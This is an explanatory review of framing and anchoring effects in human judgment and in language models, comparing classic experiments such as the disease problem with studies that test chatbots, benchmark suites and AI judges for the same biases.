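# Framing and anchoring effects in language models, and what they mean for AI judges

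## Framing and anchoring in people, and what a test on a language model measures

A framing effect occurs when describing the same facts differently changes a choice or judgment. Anchoring occurs when a number shown beforehand pulls an estimate or score towards it. Psychologists documented these effects in people in the 1970s and early 1980s, and both became standard examples of how human judgment departs from the economist's model of rational choice. Researchers now run similar experiments on language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The results matter because companies use these models to grade and train other models, and the public asks them for advice on health and money.

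### The disease problem

Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, asked students at Stanford University and the University of British Columbia to imagine that the United States was preparing for an outbreak that would probably kill 600 people, and to choose between two programmes. One group of 152 read about lives saved, and another of 155 read about deaths.

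| Wording | Safe option | Gamble | Share choosing the gamble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lives saved | 200 people will be saved | 1/3 chance of saving all 600, 2/3 chance of saving nobody | 28% |
| Lives lost | 400 people will die | 1/3 chance that nobody dies, 2/3 chance that all 600 die | 78% |

Every option in the table has the same expected outcome of 200 people saved and 400 dead. The safe option guarantees that result, while the gamble saves 1/3 × 600 + 2/3 × 0 = 200 people on average, with 1/3 × 0 + 2/3 × 600 = 400 expected deaths. A cautious person can still reasonably prefer the safe option, and a bold person the gamble. But attitudes to risk don't explain why most of one group chose the safe option and most of the other chose the gamble, when the only difference was whether the options were described in terms of lives saved or deaths. Tversky and Kahneman saw the same reversal among university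 faculty and physicians. It violates what decision theorists call description invariance, the rule that equivalent descriptions of a choice should lead to the same preference.

The explanation Tversky and Kahneman gave was prospect theory, which they had published two years earlier. According to the theory, people value changes from a reference point, a neutral state that counts as zero, and the wording of a problem can move that point. "200 people will be saved" invites the reader to start from 600 deaths and count upwards, while "400 people will die" invites the reader to start from nobody dead and count down. The value function that turns these changes into subjective worth is S-shaped, so each further life saved adds a little less than the one before, and each further death hurts a little less. It is also steeper for losses than for gains, a property known as loss aversion. Kühberger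 (2023), in *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects*, gives the formula from the 1992 version of the theory, with the median values that Tversky and Kahneman estimated:

v(x) = x^0.88 for a gain (x ≥ 0)

v(x) = −2.25 × (−x)^0.88 for a loss (x < 0)

The value function predicts the reversal in the disease problem even when the probabilities are taken at face value. Saving 200 people for certain is worth 200^0.88, or about 106, and the gamble is worth 1/3 × 600^0.88, or about 93, so the safe option is preferred. In the loss wording, 400 certain deaths are worth −2.25 × 400^0.88, or about −439, and the gamble is worth 2/3 × (−2.25 × 600^0.88), or about −418, so the gamble is preferred. The reversal comes from the curvature alone, because the loss-aversion factor of 2.25 multiplies both losses and doesn't change which is larger. Loss aversion matters in bets that mix gains with losses,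 such as an even-money coin toss, which people are reluctant to accept. The full theory also replaces probabilities with decision weights, which shrink moderate and high probabilities and so, like the curve, favor the safe option for gains and the gamble for losses.

The general shape of the curve has held up. *Meta-Analysis of Risk-Taking Propensities* (Imai, Nunnari and colleagues, 2025) pooled 812 estimates of the theory's parameters from 166 papers and found, on average, the diminishing sensitivity that the theory assumes. The theory fits individuals less well. Kühberger points out that it doesn't account for error, so taken literally it predicts that everyone picks the safe option under gain wording and gambles under loss wording. In the 1981 experiment, about a quarter of each group did the opposite.

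The 1981 experiment also found a larger shift than most later studies. Meta-analyses usually report the effect as Cohen's d, the difference between two groups measured in standard deviations. Kühberger's first meta-analysis, in 1998, covered more than 100 studies with about 30,000 participants and found an effect of 0.31. An update with Steiger in 2018, corrected for journals' tendency to publish only positive results, found 0.52, and a replication project called Many Labs, which counted every result, found 0.60. In a 1999 meta-analysis of problems closely modelled on the original, 63% of people chose the safe option under gain wording and 41% under loss wording, a difference of 22 percentage points, compared with 50 in 1981. A 2022 study by DeKay and colleagues, which varied the numbers, the topic and the layout, found an average difference of about 26 points. A shift of 20 to 30 points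 is therefore a fairer human baseline than 50.

Framing affects people's choices, but the reason is less settled. Query theory, a rival to prospect theory, holds that people call up reasons one after another and that the frame determines which reasons come first. It does not require people to feel pain at a loss. *A meta-analysis of query theory, a psychological process account of framing effects* (Composto, Duncan and colleagues, 2025) pooled 27 papers on the theory, covering both risky and other decisions. When experimenters manipulated the order of the reasons, the effect of the frame on choice fell from d = 0.92 to 0.39.

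### Types of framing

The disease problem is a case of risky-choice framing, in which a person chooses between a safe option and a gamble, with both described as gains or both as losses. Levin, Schneider and Gaeth, whose 1998 classification is the usual one, distinguished it from attribute framing and goal framing. Attribute framing describes a single property of one thing positively or negatively. For example, people rate a treatment more highly when it is described as having an 85% survival rate than when it is described as having a 15% mortality rate. Goal framing is used to persuade people, as when a leaflet tells patients what they gain by attending a screening or what they lose by staying away.

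The evidence for these designs is uneven. Piñon and Gambara's *A meta-analytic review of framming effect* covered 51 studies from 1997 to 2003 and found effects of 0.437 for risky-choice framing, 0.260 for attribute framing and 0.444 for goal framing. The goal-framing figure now looks too high. Kühberger cites later meta-analyses of gain and loss messages that put the effect on persuasion at around 0.10. He considers only the risky-choice effect firmly established and sees modest support for attribute framing. A language model unaffected by goal frames would therefore not differ much from people.

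The distinction between equivalent frames and emphasis framing matters more for reading the research on models. Equivalent frames are two descriptions that state the same facts, so a consistent judge should answer both alike. Emphasis framing adds or stresses some facts, so the two versions no longer carry the same information. In an example from the political scientist James Druckman, a speaker can present government assistance to the poor as a humanitarian act or as a matter of public spending. A reader who supports it in one version and opposes it in the other is not being inconsistent, because each version raises different considerations. In one count of 380 framing papers from 1997 to 2007, about 60% studied emphasis framing and only about 20% used equivalent frames.

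Framing experiments on language models sometimes change the situation as well as the wording. Payne (2025), in *An Analysis of AI Decision Under Risk*, gave GPT-4o, o3, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 (with and without extended thinking) a coach's decision in the last two minutes of a championship game. Every tactic was worth half a point on average in both versions, but the game was tied in the gain version and the team was 15 points behind in the loss version. Across all the answers, the models chose the riskiest tactic 85.6% of the time in the loss version and 0.8% of the time in the gain version. But a coach who is 15 points down with two minutes to play has reasons to gamble that a coach in a tied game lacks, so the result shows that the models responded to the situation and cannot show that they responded to wording alone.

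### Anchoring

In the classic anchoring experiment, which Tversky and Kahneman described in 1974, each participant watched the spin of a wheel of fortune rigged to stop at 10 or 65. The participant said whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African was higher or lower than that number, and then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25% among those who had seen a 10 and 45% among those who had seen a 65. The anchors differed by 55 points and the medians by 20, so more than a third of the difference between two arbitrary numbers carried over to the estimates. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

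The experimenters used a wheel to make it obvious that the number was useless as evidence. Anchors outside the laboratory are seldom so obviously useless. An examiner who sees a colleague's mark and moves towards it may be anchoring, or may be sensibly taking account of a second opinion, and we can't tell which from the movement alone.

Anchoring questions usually have a correct answer, which is useful to an experimenter. *CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) relies on this to test language models. It defines a bias as a systematic departure from a computable correct answer, and it presents every item twice, with and without the trigger. For example, a model might estimate how common a disease is after first reading a question about whether the figure is above or below 80%. The paper measures bias as the difference between the paired answers. In the disease problem, neither programme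 is the correct choice, so a critic can only compare the answers to the two wordings. A difference between them counts as an error only if the wordings are equivalent.

### The objection that frames carry information

The psychologist David Mandel argued in 2014 that the two versions are not equivalent. He suggested that people read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200" and "400 people will die" as "at least 400". On that reading, the safe option is better in the first version than in the second, so switching is sensible. When Mandel asked 147 people how they read the numbers in such incomplete descriptions, 64% reported the "at least" reading and 30% the exact one. In another experiment, he added the word "exactly" to the numbers. With the original wording, 58% chose the safe option when it was described as a gain and 26% when it was described as a loss. With "exactly" added, the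 figures were 59% and 43%. The gap fell from 32 percentage points to 16, but with about 38 people in each group, the reduction could easily have been due to chance.

Simmons and Nelson (2013), in *Exactly*, repeated the procedure from Mandel's paper with about 98 people per group and found a strong framing effect even when the wording included "exactly". Their colleague Uri Simonsohn had used the word in a classroom version for years. Among 250 recent students, 63% chose to save exactly 200 people and 25% chose to let exactly 400 die. Money gambles also produce the effect, and it hardly makes sense to read the amounts in them as "at least" that much.

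A related criticism, which has held up better, is that the safe option in the disease problem states only half of its outcome, the 200 saved or the 400 dead, while the gamble states both halves. Kühberger found in 1995 that the effect disappeared once the safe option read "200 people will be saved and 400 people will not be saved". DeKay and Dou (2024), in *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Result Partly From Mismatched Option Descriptions*, tested this more broadly by combining 18 descriptions of the options into 81 pairs of gain and loss versions. Mismatched descriptions accounted for part of the effect, but a considerable part remained. DeKay (2026), in *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Persist When Option Descriptions are Matched and Complete*, replicated those findings with 1,697 people, 477 of whom chose between completely described options. Incomplete wording therefore increases the framing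 effect in people but isn't its only cause, so a researcher testing whether a language model responds to the frame itself should state both halves of the safe option's outcome.

The psychologists Shlomi Sher and Craig McKenzie argue that a speaker's choice of description can itself inform the listener. *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes* (McKenzie, Sher and colleagues, 2025) separates logical equivalence, where the truth of one description guarantees the truth of the other, from information equivalence, where a listener learns nothing more from one than from the other. A cup with water at the halfway line is both half full and half empty, but people are more likely to call it half empty if it used to be full, so a listener who hears "half empty" learns something about the cup's past. In an earlier study, people playing a research supervisor gave a team more money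 when they read that 30 of its 50 projects had succeeded than when they read that 20 had failed. Sher and McKenzie reversed the roles and asked people to describe a strong or a weak team to a manager. People more often gave the strong team's record as a number of successes, so a supervisor who rewards the positive description is responding to a real, if weak, recommendation.

This works well for attribute framing but less well for the disease problem. There, the safe option and the gamble are worded the same way, so the explanation requires that a speaker's choice of "saved" recommend one over the other. McKenzie and colleagues concede that nobody has established that it does. For risky choices they argue instead that a rational person's preferences can have gaps. Someone whose values do not settle how to weigh 200 certain survivors against a chance of saving everyone may reasonably pick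 either option, and may pick differently on different days. Many participants seem to agree. In two experiments that Deborah Frisch published in 1993, only 69% and 47% of those who had switched their choice between versions thought that the two versions called for the same treatment, whereas Kahneman and Tversky maintained that people who notice their own inconsistency want to be rid of it.

A shift between wordings counts as an error if the wordings give the listener the same relevant information and the question is definite enough that both answers cannot be right. The disease problem probably meets the first condition but may well fail the second. Grading meets the second, because a grader who agrees that an answer is correct and on another occasion agrees that the same answer is incorrect has made at least one mistake. The defence that a speaker's choice of words conveys information is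 also weak for grading. An engineer typically writes the instructions for an automated grader once and applies them to thousands of answers, so the wording cannot hint at the quality of any particular one. The defence is more plausible for advice. When a patient asks a chatbot about "a 15% chance of dying", the phrasing may reveal a fear or a comparison with some other treatment.

### From people to models

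In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing. That writing records human choices and may include psychology papers that print the disease problem with its usual result, so a model could reproduce the human pattern from either source. Instruction tuning then trains the model further on examples of instructions and good replies. A conversational model is a chat model that answers directly, whereas developers train a reasoning model to work through a problem at length first.

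An LLM (large language model) judge is a language model asked to grade, classify or compare outputs from people or other models. A reward model gives a prompt and response a score that represents human preference, and developers use these scores to train other models to produce responses that score well. If the scores depended on irrelevant wording, training could pass that flaw on to those models.

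The framing gap measures the effect of wording in the disease problem and its variants. It is the share choosing the safe option under gain wording minus the share choosing it under loss wording, in percentage points. For Tversky and Kahneman's students it was 72 − 22 = 50. A positive gap is in the usual human direction, and a gap of zero means the wording did not change the totals.

Each answer in those shares comes from a different person, whereas a language model's answers usually come from asking one model the same question many times. The software picks each word partly at random, using probabilities that the model assigns, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. The same prompt can therefore produce the safe option on one run and the gamble on the next, which is called run-to-run variation. When all the answers come from one model, a figure of 28% is the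 share of runs that produced an answer, not the share of people who chose it.

Ignoring variation between runs makes framing effects appear where none exist. Suppose a model picks the safe option in half of its runs whatever the wording. Its true framing gap is zero, but a researcher who asks once in each wording will see the two answers disagree half the time. With 30 runs per wording, the estimated gap still has a 95% margin of error of about 25 percentage points either way, which is as large as the typical human effect. With 120 runs, the margin is about 13 points.

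Setting the temperature to zero, as Huang and colleagues do, removes most of the randomness but also distorts the results. The model then always gives its likelier answer, so a drop in the probability of the safe option from 51% to 49% looks like a complete reversal, while a drop from 99% to 55% does not show at all.

Repeating a prompt does not solve every problem, because a model's answers can be consistent and still depend on the exact wording of the scenario. Chandramouli and Gernand (2026), in *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, tested GPT-4.1, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Qwen3 235B and Llama 4 Maverick in November 2026, running every prompt 30 times in fresh conversations. They also wrote two paraphrases of each scenario, keeping the numbers and the gain or loss wording unchanged. When the models were given only the scenario, the framing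 gap differed between versions by 7 to 50 points, depending on the model. With 30 runs per prompt, sampling noise could explain a difference of 7 points but not one of 50. Most tests since the first ones on GPT-3 have given the model a short fixed story and recorded which option it picks. A gap found with a single phrasing may be due as much to that phrasing as to the gain or loss framing.

The order of the options can also distort the results. In Huang and colleagues' comparison tasks, the choice depended on which item came first in 30% of cases for GPT-4o-mini, 56% for Llama-3.3-70B and 66% for Qwen2.5-72B. If the safe option always came first, a model that favored the first option would appear cautious, so Chandramouli and Gernand shuffled the safe option's position on every run.

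## The classic framing problem and large test sets put to language models

Before ChatGPT was released, Jones and Steinhardt (2022) gave the disease problem to a version of GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, in *Capturing Failures of Large Language Models via Human Cognitive Biases*. Their prompts kept the structure of the 1981 problem but used eight sizes for the population at risk, from 60 to 6,000, and eleven values for the share that the safe option would save, from 1/6 to 5/6. The gamble's chance of saving everyone always equaled that share, so both options had the same expected outcome. Swapping the labels A and B and the order of the options gave 8 × 11 × 4 = 352 prompts in each of the two wordings, or 704 in all.

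| Chance that the gamble saves everyone | Chose the gamble, lives saved | Chose the gamble, deaths | Framing gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/2 | 11.3% | 60.0% | 48.7 |
| Exactly 1/2 | 21.9% | 46.9% | 25.0 |
| Above 1/2 | 84.4% | 93.8% | 9.4 |
| All prompts | 45.4% | 74.1% | 28.7 |

The overall gap of about 29 points is within the usual human range of 20 to 30, but it depends on the mix of probabilities in the prompts. When the gamble was more likely to fail than to succeed, as in the original problem, the gap was 49 points, almost the same as among the students in the 1981 experiment. When the gamble was likely to succeed, GPT-3 usually took it in either wording, even though the safe option in those prompts saved proportionally more people. Jones and Steinhardt suggest that people might do the same, which the original experiment couldn't show because it used only one probability.

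The prompts said "Exactly 200 people will be saved", so Mandel's "at least" reading does not explain the result well. But like the original problem, they left half of the safe option's outcome unstated. Marcel Binz and Eric Schulz reported in 2023 that GPT-3 also showed a framing effect on classic vignettes and behaved like people on several other tasks from cognitive psychology.

Talboy and Fuller (2023), in *Challenging the appearance of machine intelligence*, gave chatbots the problem in its published wording. They tested ChatGPT (then running GPT-3.5) and Google's Bard in March 2023, and tested both again in August along with GPT-4. In four of the five pairs of answers, the chatbot chose the safe programme when the options described lives saved and the gamble when they described deaths. The exception was Bard in August, which chose the safe programme both times. The chatbots' explanations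 were not always coherent. In March, ChatGPT rejected the programme with 400 certain deaths, explaining that this was worse than the gamble's worst case of 600. GPT-4 correctly calculated that both programmes in the lives-saved version would save 200 people on average, and then preferred the certain one.

Talboy and Fuller recorded one answer per wording in each session, so any single reversal could be due to run-to-run variation, though four in the same direction are less likely to be. A bigger problem is that they opened every session by telling the chatbot to imagine being a human without access to reference materials. A model that follows this instruction well should answer as people do, so the result can't show how the chatbots would have chosen without that instruction.

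Both papers also tested anchoring, with less success. Jones and Steinhardt gave GPT-3 a bound on the answer to a general-knowledge question (for example, that the Mississippi is longer than 1,000 miles) and then asked for the figure. With bounds set 50% above or below the true value, the estimate moved towards the bound in 12 of 28 cases and away from it in 3, while 9 of the answers were gibberish. Because the bounds were true, moving towards them was not clearly a mistake, whereas moving towards a random number from a wheel of fortune would be. Talboy and Fuller used a wheel that had supposedly landed on 95, but they asked only whether 95 was higher or lower than the percentage of African countries in the United Nations. They never asked for an estimate, so they could not measure how much the number would have affected it.

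### Answering from memory

Pretraining data that includes the disease problem and its usual result can make a model look more or less susceptible to framing than it is. The model could pick the popular answer to each version because that is how the text normally continues, even if gain and loss wording doesn't generally affect its answers. It could also answer both versions consistently because the data describes the problem as a famous trap, while framing still changes its answers to less familiar questions.

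This is a general problem in testing language models, called contamination, in which the test items or close copies of them were in the training data. Outsiders can rarely check for it because most developers do not publish that data, but experimenters can change the problem. The results for GPT-3 offer some reassurance because the prompts with a chance below one half used five different fractions, including the familiar 1/3. If the gap had come from 1/3 alone, the average over all five could not have exceeded 20 points. It was 49, so GPT-3 was not simply repeating the original item. It may still have picked up the pattern from the story, since every prompt was about a deadly disease.

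### New scenarios, with and without more information

Chandramouli and Gernand also varied the story, using four scenarios in which the safe option saves a third of what is at risk and the gamble saves all or none of it. An outbreak threatens 600 people, a reserve fund could lose $600,000, a storm threatens 600 units of municipal equipment, and a wildfire threatens 600 hectares of forest. The gamble has a 1-in-3 chance of success in the outbreak and the storm. In the fund and wildfire scenarios, the chance is somewhere between 10% and 50%, so a reader can't tell which option is better on average.

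The original set described the outbreak and the fund only in terms of gains, and the storm and the wildfire only in terms of losses. A difference between the wordings could have come from the topics, so the researchers added a version of each scenario with the same facts in the opposite wording. The six models, from 2024 and 2025, made 11,519 choices, including those on the paraphrases.

The main comparison leaves out the paraphrases so that every topic counts equally in both wordings. When GPT-4.1 read only the scenario, it chose the safe option in all 120 gain-worded runs and in 46 of the 120 loss-worded runs. Its framing gap was 100 − 38.3 = 61.7 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 52 to 70.

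In other runs, Chandramouli and Gernand let the model read more before choosing. They offered seven information cards, on cost, benefits, timing, reliability, the worst case, side effects and who would be affected, each with a line about both options. The model named up to two, three or four cards, read them and then chose an option. It nearly always took as many cards as the limit allowed.

| Model | Gap with no cards | Up to 2 cards | Up to 3 cards | Up to 4 cards |
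|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79 | 44 | 28 | 32 |
| Qwen3 235B | 69 | 2 | 7 | 10 |
| GPT-4.1 | 62 | 11 | 6 | 4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 60 | 36 | 59 | 66 |
| GPT-4o | 41 | 15 | 9 | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27 | 17 | 9 | 7 |

Before most of the runs, the researchers decided that a gap smaller than 10 points would matter little in practice. This is a generous threshold, between a third and a half of the typical human gap. They counted a result as within the threshold only if its whole 95% interval lay between −10 and +10 points. They counted it as swayed if the gap was at least 10 points and the interval excluded zero, and as inconclusive otherwise. All six models were swayed when they had no cards. Of the 18 results with cards, ten were swayed, six were inconclusive and only two were within the threshold (Qwen3 with two cards and GPT-4.1 with four). GPT-4.1 gambled in 5 of the 120 loss-worded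 runs and barely qualified, with an interval whose upper end was 9.4 points.

The written plan specified a different calculation, which included the paraphrases and so gave the original scenarios three times the weight of the mirrored ones. By that calculation, GPT-4.1 was within the threshold with two or more cards and GPT-4o with three or more. Chandramouli and Gernand report both calculations and give priority to the one that treats the topics equally, which is less favorable to these two models.

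The experiment doesn't establish that information makes a model less sensitive to wording. The models answered in one step without the cards and in two steps with them, so the change of format may explain part of the drop. The cards also favor the safe option. They describe the gamble as slower or less certain in timing, with worse side effects and more people or land exposed, and only the benefits card says anything in its favor. Under gain wording the models already chose the safe option in 83% to 100% of runs, so a general push towards safety would mainly raise the figure for loss wording. That would narrow the gap even if the models remained just as sensitive to the frame.

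Another possibility is that the cards completed the description of the safe option, which in these scenarios, as in the disease problem, mentions only the part saved or only the part lost. This seems unlikely for GPT-4.1. It gambled only under loss wording, which leaves out the amount saved, and the benefits card was the one that clearly supplied that amount. When GPT-4.1 could open two cards, it opened the benefits card in just 12% of runs and mostly read about reliability and the worst case, yet its gap still fell from 62 points to 11.

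GPT-4o-mini's gap grew as the card limit rose. Under loss wording, it chose the safe option in 60% of runs with up to two cards, 38% with up to three and 34% with up to four. It gambled more as it read more, although most of what it read counted against gambling. The format was the same at all three limits, so neither of the researchers' two explanations for a shrinking gap can explain this increase. GPT-4o-mini was also the model most sensitive to phrasing. Even with cards, its gap differed by 35 to 48 points between the original scenarios and their paraphrases.

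Once GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o could read cards, almost all of their remaining gaps came from one scenario, the outbreak worded as 400 certain deaths. Across the three card limits, GPT-4.1 chose the safe option there in 66 of 90 runs and GPT-4o in 59 of 90, compared with at least 96.7% of runs in every other scenario. Without the outbreak, their gaps at each limit were between 0 and 3 points. The outbreak is the scenario closest to the published problem, so the models may have been following a pattern from their training data. They may instead have been reacting to the explicit mention of deaths. Chandramouli and Gernand did not test which explanation was right.

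Memory of the disease problem is a weaker explanation for the results without cards. In the original set, where the loss-worded scenarios were about equipment and forest, every model had a gap of at least 23 points. However, all four scenarios reuse the numbers 600, 400 and 200, so a model might still have recognised the pattern in an unfamiliar story.

The researchers also gave the original scenarios to 198 students at Penn State, who made 792 decisions and could open up to four cards in each. When students opened no cards or only one, they chose the safe option in 69% of the gain-worded decisions and 49% of the loss-worded ones, a difference of 19 points before rounding. When they opened two or three cards, the difference was −4 points, and when they opened all four it was 6, both with wide margins of error. This resembles the drop in the models, but the students decided for themselves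 how much to read. They also saw the two gain-worded scenarios first and never saw the mirrored versions. They opened at most one card in 28% of the gain-worded decisions and 54% of the later, loss-worded ones, perhaps because they were getting tired. Chandramouli and Gernand call the comparison exploratory, and it can't show that reading the cards reduced the framing effect in people.

The researchers required every model in this experiment to reply with a single letter, and they switched off Gemini's reasoning step. They didn't test any Anthropic models or any reasoning models, which other researchers have found largely insensitive to gain-loss framing. Like Talboy and Fuller, they gave the models a role, telling each one that it was a participant in a decision-making study.

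### Test sets with thousands of items

A few carefully written scenarios may not represent the questions people ask a model, so other researchers have generated test items in bulk. Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, wrote a pair of templates for each of 30 biases and had GPT-4o fill in the details for 200 management decisions, such as whether a drug company should begin a late-stage trial. They generated five versions of each combination of bias and decision, then ran the resulting 30,000 tests on 20 models released in 2024. The models could reason freely before choosing an answer.

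Their framing test uses attribute framing and has no safe option or gamble. The model rates something on a seven-point scale after reading a percentage, which one template states positively and the other negatively. For most of the biases, the score comes from a simple formula:

m = k × (a₁ − a₂) / max(a₁, a₂)

Here a₁ and a₂ are the answers to the two templates, and k is +1 or −1 depending on how the test orders the answer options. A score of 0 means the answers are the same, and a positive score means they differ in the usual human direction. If a model gives a rating of 5 in the positive version and 3 in the negative one, the score is (5 − 3) / 5 = 0.4. The average framing score across the models was 0.41, about the same as in this example. Only one of the 30 biases, a tendency to ask for information that could not change the decision, had a clearly higher average.

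Dividing by the larger answer makes the score depend on where on the scale the ratings fall. A one-point drop scores 0.5 if it is from 2 to 1, but 0.14 if it is from 7 to 6. Two models with the same score may therefore have changed their ratings by different amounts, and none of these scores can be converted into a framing gap.

The anchoring test has a similar design. In one example, the model plays a marketing manager who must decide what share of a budget to spend on promoting a new service. In one version, the model is simply asked for the percentage. In the other, it is first asked whether it intends to allocate more than 87%. The average anchoring score was 0.39, with individual models ranging from −0.05 for WizardLM-2 7B to 0.67 for Claude 3 Haiku. There is no single correct allocation, and a manager might reasonably take the question as a sign that somebody considers 87% plausible.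 The score therefore measures how much the number shifts the answer, but doesn't show that the shift makes the answer worse.

Knipper, Knipper and colleagues (2025), in *The Bias is in the Details*, tested 45 models for eight biases, including framing. Working with psychologists, they wrote 220 scenario templates, filled each one in 25 ways and presented each version at five levels of detail, for a total of 27,500 prompts. They ran 20 of the models at several temperatures and collected nearly 2.9 million responses in all. For each model, they report the share of responses that did not show the bias being tested. On the framing items, this share ranged from 13% for Qwen2.5-1.5B to 94% for o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model.

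Some of the framing items compare options that differ in substance as well as wording. In Knipper and colleagues' example, the user must choose between a surgeon with an 11% mortality rate and one with an 83% success rate. The first is better, since 89% of that surgeon's patients survive, and the researchers count a choice of the second as framing bias. A model might choose the second because of the positive wording or because it fails to convert the mortality rate into a survival rate. To tell which, a researcher would need to reverse the wording and see whether the choice changed.

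Another category, which the paper calls prospect theory bias, uses a stricter standard of rational choice than most economists would. In its example, the choice is between a sure 100 coins and a gamble with an 80% chance of winning 200 and a 20% chance of losing 50. The gamble is worth 150 coins on average, and the paper counts taking the sure 100 as bias. But a cautious person can reasonably accept a lower average for certainty, so the choice isn't by itself an error.

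These differences affect which models look susceptible. Eight models appear in both test sets, and their framing results hardly agree.

| Model | Framing score, Malberg and colleagues | Biased responses to framing items, Knipper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.10 | 73.8% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.35 | 58.8% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.37 | 44.2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.39 | 71.3% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.44 | 84.2% |
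| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.46 | 41.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.47 | 68.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.53 | 58.5% |

Llama 3.2 1B, the smallest of these models, had the lowest framing score of the 20 that Malberg and colleagues tested, but it gave the biased answer to almost three quarters of the framing items from Knipper and colleagues. Different scoring methods explain part of this gap. A model that answers at random gives similar ratings to both wordings on average, so Malberg and colleagues' method gives it a score close to zero. On Knipper and colleagues' items, a model that guesses between two answers gives the biased one half the time. Llama 3.2 1B also failed to settle on an option in a third of all the tests by Malberg and colleagues, who suspect that its low scores do not reflect good reasoning. A model can therefore get a low bias score because it isn't following the question, or a high one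 because it can't do the arithmetic.

### Comparisons with a right answer

When every question has a correct answer, a researcher can check whether a model is wrong and whether its errors follow the wording. Shafiei, Saffari and Moosavi (2025), in *More or Less Wrong*, wrote 300 problems that compare two people, for example by the hours they spend on home repairs. The model must say whether the second person's total is more than, less than or equal to the first person's. Each problem comes with 14 prompts, some neutral and others including "more", "less" or "equal", either in a direct question or in a background remark such as that one person often spends more. Strictly, such a remark is emphasis framing, because it adds a claim about the person's habits, but the correct answer depends only on the figures in the problem.

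To find the direction of the errors, Shafiei and colleagues calculated a rate for each of the three possible answers:

directional error for "more" = wrong answers of "more" / problems whose correct answer is not "more"

"More" is the correct answer to 87 of the 300 problems and wrong for the other 213. When the models had to answer in one word, they often answered "more" where it was wrong, even with neutral prompts. The error rate ranged from 26% for Claude Sonnet 3.7, or about 55 of the 213 problems, to 93% for Qwen2.5-3B, or about 198. The other models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Haiku 3.5 and Qwen2.5-7B, all tested in May 2025.

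Adding a comparative word shifted the errors towards that word. The shift was clearest for "equal". The models rarely gave that answer by mistake when the prompt was neutral, but the rate of wrong "equal" answers rose as high as 94% when the prompt contained the word. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7 were steadier than the smaller models, and their error rates stayed at or below 55% except when a background remark suggested equality.

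These shifts are clearly errors, whereas a reversal on the disease problem may not be, but it is harder to tell what causes them. Language models tend to reuse nearby text, and Jones and Steinhardt saw an extreme case in Codex, an OpenAI model for writing code. When they placed an unrelated function containing only the placeholder command "pass" before a programming task, Codex repeated that line in 93% of its answers, and the share of correct programs fell from 33% to 3%. The models in the comparison test may similarly have copied a word from the question. They may also have failed at the arithmetic and used the only hint available, which would fit the high error rates on neutral prompts and the finding by Shafiei and colleagues that models made fewer of these errors when they could write out their reasoning. People using a chatbot seldom demand a one-word reply, so error rates from the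 one-word test are a poor guide to how often a stray "more" would change the answer they receive.

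## Direct comparisons between language models and people

A framing effect in a language model can resemble the human one in direction, size, or the conditions under which it appears. Direction is the weakest test, because a model whose answers shifted at random would pass it half the time. Size matters when people want to use a model as an adviser or a substitute for human participants. Comparing conditions is the most informative about the cause, because if changing a detail of an experiment strengthens the effect in both people and a model, the two effects may work in a similar way.

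A direct comparison requires giving people and models the same items. Chandramouli and Gernand did this with students, Ge and colleagues ran a matched human experiment on gain-loss framing, and other researchers have compared models with doctors on a lung cancer problem. The studies below cover ratings, legal judgments and moral decisions.

### Direction and size

Suri and colleagues made an early comparison in *Do Large Language Models Show Decision Heuristics Similar to Humans?* (2023). They gave ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, and a group of people a positive or a negative description of a medicine and asked them to rate its efficacy from 1 to 7. ChatGPT answered 5 in all 11 positive trials and 4 in all 11 negative ones. People averaged 5.2 with the positive description and 4.6 with the negative one. Both shifted in the same direction, ChatGPT by 1 point and people by 0.6, but the sizes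 of the shifts are hard to compare. A model that gives the same whole number every time can only shift by whole points, so this experiment could not have found a shift of 0.6 in ChatGPT even if its underlying tendency matched the human one.

In *Comparing the Framing Effect in Humans and LLMs on Naturally Occurring Texts*, Lior, Nacchace and Stanovsky (2025) built a dataset called WildFrame by collecting 1,000 real texts with a clear sentiment and rewriting each in a more positive or more negative light. They then asked people and eleven models to judge the sentiment of the rewritten texts. Every model's responses correlated with people's at 0.52 or higher, and positive rewriting influenced both people and models more than negative rewriting did. The GPT models were the least human-like.

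A correlation of 0.52 is moderate, and means that people's responses account for about a quarter of the variation in the model's (0.52² ≈ 0.27). Correlation also doesn't measure the size of the shifts, so a model whose answers shifted exactly twice as far as people's on every text would have a correlation of 1. A changed answer here isn't necessarily a mistake, because judging sentiment includes judging tone.

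### The order of evidence in criminal cases

Bessis, Wills and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Decision Biases in GPT*, tested all three kinds of resemblance in one experiment. They varied the order of the evidence but not its wording. This isn't framing in the strict sense, but the facts stay the same, as they do with equivalent frames. They used six simplified Polish criminal cases, each with one passage suggesting guilt and one suggesting innocence. The human data came from an earlier study of 120 people in Poland, including judges, prosecutors, defense attorneys and people without legal training. The researchers ran GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 on English translations, 720 times each.

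At the end, everyone rated the defendant from 1 (definitely innocent) to 10 (definitely guilty). In half of the conditions, they also gave a rating after the first passage. The table shows the average final rating.

| | One rating, innocence passage last | One rating, guilt passage last | Two ratings, innocence passage last | Two ratings, guilt passage last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 4.54 | 5.38 | 4.00 | 5.77 |
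| GPT-4o | 3.54 | 4.77 | 4.24 | 6.04 |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.79 | 5.02 | 4.75 | 5.35 |

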